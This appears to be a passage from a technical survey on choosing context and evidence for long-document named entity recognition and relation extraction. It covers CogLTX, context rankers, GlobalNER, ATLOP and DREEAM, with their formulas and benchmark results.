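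This method can mislabel repeated evidence. If two blocks both say that Zywiec is a brewer, removing either one hardly changes the error, so the program may label both irrelevant and drop them from the next round of training.

On NewsQA, a set of questions about long news articles, CogLTX reached an F1 of 70.1, compared with 66.3 for RoBERTa-large with a sliding window. CogLTX used the smaller RoBERTa, so model size can't explain the gain. Ding and colleagues think it helps to combine the first and last sentences of an article, which a sliding window often separates.

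Memory use stays constant as the document gets longer, though computation increases because the judge has to process every block. By comparison, training BERT-large on a single 1,500-token text takes about 14.6 gigabytes of memory.

Tagging seems to benefit from context, since Luoma and Pyysalo gained up to 2 points by adding neighbouring sentences. Ding and colleagues did not test tagging because they thought it rarely needs other sentences. The amount of computation is a better reason to avoid CogLTX for tagging. Each piece of text to be tagged would be a separate query, so a document of 65 blocks would require over 4,000 passes through the judge for the first search alone.

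### Ranking context for names in novels

A method that needs less computation is to collect a few candidate sentences with simple rules and rank only those. Amalvy, Labatut and Dufour (2023) did this in *Learning to Rank Context for Named Entity Recognition Using a Synthetic Dataset* for the first chapters of 40 English novels, drawing candidates from each full novel.

No dataset shows which sentences help a tagger, so the researchers used Alpaca, a generative model, to write some. For each distinct name in the training data, Alpaca wrote one sentence meant to make the name's type clear. The sentence could describe the entity, show a person doing something or show someone travelling to a place. For a line of dialogue addressed to Croaker, for example, Alpaca wrote that he "was whistling a jaunty tune" as he walked through the park, which shows that Croaker is a person.

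Some of the irrelevant examples were random sentences from other novels, and others were sentences that Alpaca had written for a different name. The second kind was necessary because many random sentences contain no name. With only random sentences as irrelevant examples, the ranker learned to favour any sentence that contained a name.

Amalvy and colleagues trained BERT on about 2,700 of these pairs to score how relevant a possible context is to a sentence, from 0 to 1. To tag a sentence, the program collects up to 32 candidates: eight from just before it, eight from just after it, eight that share a noun with it and eight that a standard word-matching search ranks highest. The program adds the three highest-scoring candidates to the sentence, in the order they appear in the text. The tagger processes all four together, and the program keeps only the tags for the original sentence.

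Adding the sentences chosen by the ranker raised F1 by about 1 point over tagging each sentence alone. The ranker generally beat neighbouring sentences, the two word-matching rules and a random choice from the same candidates. Adding a few neighbouring sentences also beat using no context, so the ranker's lead over them must be less than a point or so. The benefit varied a lot between books. With one retrieved sentence, the ranker was at least as good as the other methods on only half of the novels, but on *The Black Company* it raised F1 by 8.1 points over no retrieval.

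The ranker did much worse when it could choose only from the current chapter, which is good evidence that distant text helps. The synthetic labels seem to matter less. Rankers trained on human-labelled search results did almost as well, and an Alpaca model with 13 billion parameters produced no better training data than one with 7 billion. The ranker scored 98.0 on its own synthetic test, so telling Alpaca's sentences from the irrelevant ones must be much easier than finding useful sentences in a novel.

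Retrieval mostly raised recall and sometimes lowered precision. The ranker also scores each candidate separately, so it may choose three sentences with the same information about one name and no sentences about another. Although each candidate is short, a chapter of 200 sentences can require 6,400 scores.

### Searching for the name instead of the sentence

A search can also fail because it matches the wrong words. In *GlobalNER*, Hsu and Su (2023) give the example of the post "black widow dresses up for london fashion week and party in style!" A web search for the whole post returned a passage about Nasty Gal because it matched words such as "dresses", "party" and "style". Searches for "black widow" and "london fashion week" found pages about the two names.

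Their program therefore detects the likely names first, then searches once for each name and once for the whole sentence. It looks in the document collection, Wikipedia and the web. To rank the results, it compares each token i of the original sentence with every token j of the retrieved one:

R = Σᵢ αᵢ · maxⱼ(xᵢ · yⱼ) / Σᵢ αᵢ

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are token vectors and αᵢ is the importance of token i. In the simplest version, α is 1 for tokens in a name and 0 for all others, so a result scores highly only if it contains something similar to the name. When all tokens had equal weight, the most useful sentence about the Empire State Building, which described it as a skyscraper, ranked 13th, behind sentences about the weather and the view.

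On WNUT17, a collection of noisy posts from Twitter and web forums, GlobalNER reached an F1 of 61.6, compared with 60.5 for an earlier system that searched only for whole sentences. GlobalNER also used more sources, so better queries may not explain the whole gain. The method depends on a detector's first guess about where the names are, and it runs no separate search for a name the detector misses.

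### Weighting other mentions of the same name

Retrieved text can be misleading even when it contains the right name. Zywiec is also a town in Poland, so a sentence about the town would be poor evidence for tagging the brewer. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the tagger weight what it retrieves. For each word, the program finds up to four other sentences in the document with the same word. If h is the word's vector in its own sentence and h̃ₖ its vector in the k-th retrieved sentence, then

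eₖ = vᵀ tanh(W₁h + W₂h̃ₖ + b)

Softmax turns the scores eₖ into weights αₖ for averaging the retrieved vectors:

H̃ = Σₖ αₖ h̃ₖ

The attention here has only a handful of competitors, so dilution is hardly a concern. A learned gate r, like the one that merges overlapping segments, then limits how much the retrieved text can change the word's vector:

D = r · h + (1 − r) · g

The vector g combines h with the retrieved average H̃. Where an entry of r is close to 1, the tagger relies on the original sentence.

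Retrieving sentences from the same document raised F1 by 0.4 to 1.3 points in English, German and Dutch. For names that occur only once, the program can also retrieve sentences from other documents on similar topics. Using both sources raised F1 by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The tagger was a recurrent network without BERT, so the gains may be smaller for an encoder that already uses a full window of text.

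Wang, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Global Contextual Information for Document-level Named Entity Recognition*, measured how much it helps to filter such mentions. In one of their examples, "Bucharest" is part of the name of a football club in one sentence and a city in the dateline. Their program links every repeated word in a document and applies two filters. The first runs a small tagger several times with random parts switched off and ignores mentions whose tags remain uncertain. The second estimates whether two mentions have the same type and weights the link accordingly. F1 on CoNLL-2003 rose in small steps:

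| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Recurrent tagger with neighbouring sentences | 91.53 |
| With a plain average over repeated words | 92.00 |
| Without uncertain mentions | 92.10 |
| With links weighted by type | 92.22 |

The plain average accounts for about two thirds of the gain, probably because repeated names rarely change type. Adding vectors from BERT-large raised the score to 93.4. Luoma and Pyysalo got the same score by filling BERT's window with the sentences that follow. Their method is the better choice for short news stories because it needs no links or filters. Links between repeated words are more promising in documents that exceed the window, but they require exact matches, so a scanning error in a name breaks them.

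### How ATLOP finds text relevant to two names

Relation extraction needs more specific selection, because the relevant sentences depend on the entity pair. For example, a sentence about Okafor's birthplace is relevant to the pair of Okafor and Leeds but not to Okafor and Brightwell. If an extractor uses the same vector for Okafor in every pair, that vector must encode the information needed for all of them.

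Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling*, introduced ATLOP, which gives each pair its own summary of the document. The encoder processes the document once, with a star before and after each mention. The star in front of a mention has attention weights over all the tokens in the document, and ATLOP averages these over all mentions of the same entity. For head h, this gives the weight aₛʰ(t) from the first entity to token t, and aₒʰ(t) from the second. ATLOP multiplies the two, adds up the products over all heads and rescales the result to add up to 1:

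q(t) = Σₕ aₛʰ(t) · aₒʰ(t)

w(t) = q(t) / Σᵤ q(u)

c = Σₜ w(t) · Hₜ

Hₜ is the encoder's final vector for token t, so c is an average of the document's token vectors, weighted towards tokens relevant to both entities.

Multiplication is the important step. Suppose one token has weights of 0.50 and 0.02 from the two entities, and another has 0.20 from each. Adding the weights would favour the first token, 0.52 to 0.40. Multiplying them gives 0.01 and 0.04, so the second token counts four times as much.

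The output layer then combines c with the vectors of the two entities, eₛ and eₒ:

zₛ = tanh(Wₛeₛ + W₁c)

zₒ = tanh(Wₒeₒ + W₂c)

score(r) = zₛᵀWᵣzₒ + bᵣ

In one DocRED document, John Stanistreet was born in Bendigo, represented it in parliament and died there. For the pair Stanistreet and Bendigo, ATLOP gave high weights to "born" and "died", the evidence for the two labelled relations, and much lower weights to "elected" and "politician".

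With BERT-base, the pair-specific summary raised F1 on DocRED from 60.1 to 61.1. The gain was larger for documents with more entities, as expected if the summary helps separate one entity pair's evidence from another's.

Using attention weights this way can give too much weight to separators and punctuation. BERT puts much of its attention on these tokens, which normally has little effect because they contribute short vectors. But ATLOP applies the weights to the encoder's final vectors, which may not be short for these tokens. If both entities put half of their attention on a separator, the product there is 0.25, far more than for most words. Fine-tuning can correct this, since training also adjusts the attention, but the relation labels alone don't specify which words the attention should favour.

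### Training attention on marked evidence

DocRED's annotators also marked the sentences that support each relation. Ma, Wang and Okazaki (2023), in *DREEAM*, use these marks to train ATLOP's weights directly. Consider a three-sentence document:

> Ada Okafor runs the laboratory. The laboratory belongs to Brightwell. Okafor was born in Leeds.

To conclude that Okafor works for Brightwell, a reader needs the first two sentences. Suppose that only four words get any attention. DREEAM averages the attention over all heads in the last three layers before it multiplies, so there is one weight per entity and word:

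| Word | Sentence | Weight from Okafor | Weight from Brightwell | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| laboratory | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| belongs | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| born | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Multiplication has halved the share of "born", but not removed it. DREEAM adds up the weights in each sentence, which gives p = (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). The annotators' marks become a target with equal shares for the evidence sentences, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Training minimises the divergence between the two:

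L = Σᵢ vᵢ ln(vᵢ / pᵢ)

A sentence with vᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Here L = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.60) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.15), or about 0.51, almost entirely because the second sentence has too little weight. If training changes the shares to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), L falls to 0.11.

DREEAM returns every sentence with a share above 0.2 as evidence. It would return the first and third sentences before training, and the first and second afterwards. The full training error is the usual relation error plus L times a small constant, which is 0.1 for BERT-base.

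DREEAM needs much less memory than systems that train a separate classifier to find evidence. Such a classifier scores every sentence for every pair of entities, or about 3,000 scores for an average DocRED document. In training, DREEAM used 11.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 10.8 for ATLOP and 43 to 46 for two systems with a separate evidence classifier.

### How much evidence supervision helps

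DREEAM clearly improved the weights themselves. The F1 for finding evidence sentences rose from 42.8 to 52.1. The effect on relations was much smaller. The table also includes a later system by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Anaphor Assisted Document-Level Relation Extraction*, which adds links between names, pronouns and phrases such as "the show". The scores are F1 for relations:

| System and training data | Without evidence supervision | With evidence supervision |
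|---|---|---|
| DREEAM, human-labelled DocRED | 61.01 | 61.42 |
| DREEAM, with automatically labelled documents added | 63.82 | 65.30 |
| Lu and colleagues, DocRED | 62.33 | 62.70 |
| Lu and colleagues, Re-DocRED | 80.20 | 80.18 |

With human-labelled documents alone, the gain is at most 0.4 points. For DREEAM, the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.20, so chance could explain the difference. On the DocRED test set, DREEAM's 61.1 was no better than the 61.3 Zhou and colleagues reported for ATLOP.

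Lu and colleagues credit evidence supervision with a gain of about 1 point on both datasets, but their comparison also changes how the system uses the selected evidence at the end. In the table, that step stays the same, and the gain on Re-DocRED disappears.

The output layer may explain why better evidence weights have so little effect. ATLOP and DREEAM pass the entities' own vectors to the classifier along with the summary c. Even when evidence supervision makes the right sentences available, the classifier can still predict a relation from familiar names without using those sentences. The DocRED extractors in the masking test predicted from names most of the time.

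The large gain in the second row came from using the labels differently. DREEAM trained a teacher model on the human-marked evidence and applied it to 101,873 Wikipedia passages whose relation labels came automatically from Wikidata. A student model learned to reproduce the teacher's weights for every token and every pair, then trained on the human-labelled documents. This added 1.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. Automatic labels often name relations that the passage doesn't support, so guidance about which tokens to attend to is probably more valuable for those passages.

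Marked evidence wasn't necessary in the last round of training. The student scored 65.5 when Ma and colleagues left it out, so the human marks were useful mainly for training the teacher.

### Processing the evidence a second time

Evidence can also help after training. DREEAM copies the sentences it selected as evidence for a predicted relation into a short document and runs the extractor on that as well. It accepts the relation if the scores from the full and short documents add up to more than a threshold. This raised F1 from 61.4 to 62.6 on DocRED and, with RoBERTa-large, from 77.9 to 80.7 on Re-DocRED.

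Removing irrelevant sentences thus helped more than training the attention to avoid them. However, the method also combines two predictions and tunes a new threshold on the development set, which may explain some of the gain.

Lu and colleagues found that a model trained with evidence supervision is not the best one for the shortened document. They argue that such a model has learned to ignore much of its input, which does harm when only the relevant sentences are left. Using a model trained without evidence supervision for this step raised F1 by 0.7 points on DocRED and 1.0 on Re-DocRED, but it requires training and storing a second model.

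### Missed and scattered evidence

As with pruning, a sentence that a selector drops before encoding is lost. CogLTX reduces this risk by searching all the blocks again at each step, but any block still missing after the last step never reaches the reasoner. DREEAM's second pass is safer because the score for the whole document still counts. If that score is high enough, a relation can survive even when the short document lacks a crucial sentence.

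The risk of missing a necessary sentence grows with the number of sentences a relation needs. If a selector finds each necessary sentence with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all three sentences for a relation that needs three 73% of the time. Delaunay, Tran and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Document-level Relation Extraction (2016-2023)* that three sentences are enough for most relations in DocRED. The average relation needs 1.6 sentences.

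Some of those sentences are hard to recognise as evidence. In an example from Lu and colleagues, DocRED labels Chris Carter as the creator of Fox Mulder, a character in *The X-Files*. One sentence says that "Nisei" is an episode of *The X-Files*. Another says that "it" was written by Carter and others, and a third that "the show" centres on Mulder and another agent. The first sentence names neither Mulder nor Carter, so a search for the two names would miss it. A repeated search like CogLTX's might also fail, because "it" and "the show" don't repeat the titles they refer to. Removing the links to pronouns and similar phrases from Lu and colleagues' system lowered F1 by 0.8 points for relations across sentences and hardly changed it for relations within one sentence.

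Another problem with DREEAM is that it computes only one set of weights per entity pair, even when the pair has several relations. The sentences about Stanistreet's birth and death therefore all become evidence for both relations. This does little harm to the relation scores, since the classifier can use the same summary for both, but it makes the returned evidence less useful for checking a particular fact.

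DocRED passages average only eight sentences, so these results show how to separate relevant from irrelevant text in short passages. In a 400-sentence report, a selector has many more chances to choose the wrong sentences, and the loss from missed evidence could be much greater.

### Labels from people and from generative models

Evidence labels take a lot of work to produce because an annotator has to justify each relation as well as identify it. They also go out of date when a dataset changes. Re-DocRED more than doubled the number of labelled relations in DocRED's training set, from 38,180 to 85,932, but most of the new relations came without evidence, so 45% of its relations have no marked sentence, compared with 3.7% in DocRED. Ma and colleagues therefore used a teacher model trained on the original DocRED to supply the evidence weights for the version of DREEAM that also used automatically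 labelled documents.

Using Alpaca to generate sentences for the novels was an early attempt to replace human labels. These sentences may be too easy to recognise as evidence, because a model prompted to make a name's type clear will do so more directly than most novelists. A current language model could instead label real sentences from the document. Huang and colleagues used language models to label French medical web pages, but those labels described whole passages and did not identify which sentence supports which name or relation.

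A programmer can partly check whether a marked sentence matters by deleting it and seeing whether the predicted tag changes, but this test can miss evidence that the document repeats.

Most research on selecting evidence for encoders dates from 2020 to 2023, when the usual window was 512 tokens. An encoder like ModernBERT can read many documents whole, so they no longer need selection to fit. Selection could still help by removing distractors, but only if the selector is good. In Khan and T's tests, choosing sentences by shared words helped much less than scanning the whole document in small windows. Nobody appears to have published tests of a trained selector with ModernBERT on tagging, coreference or relation extraction.
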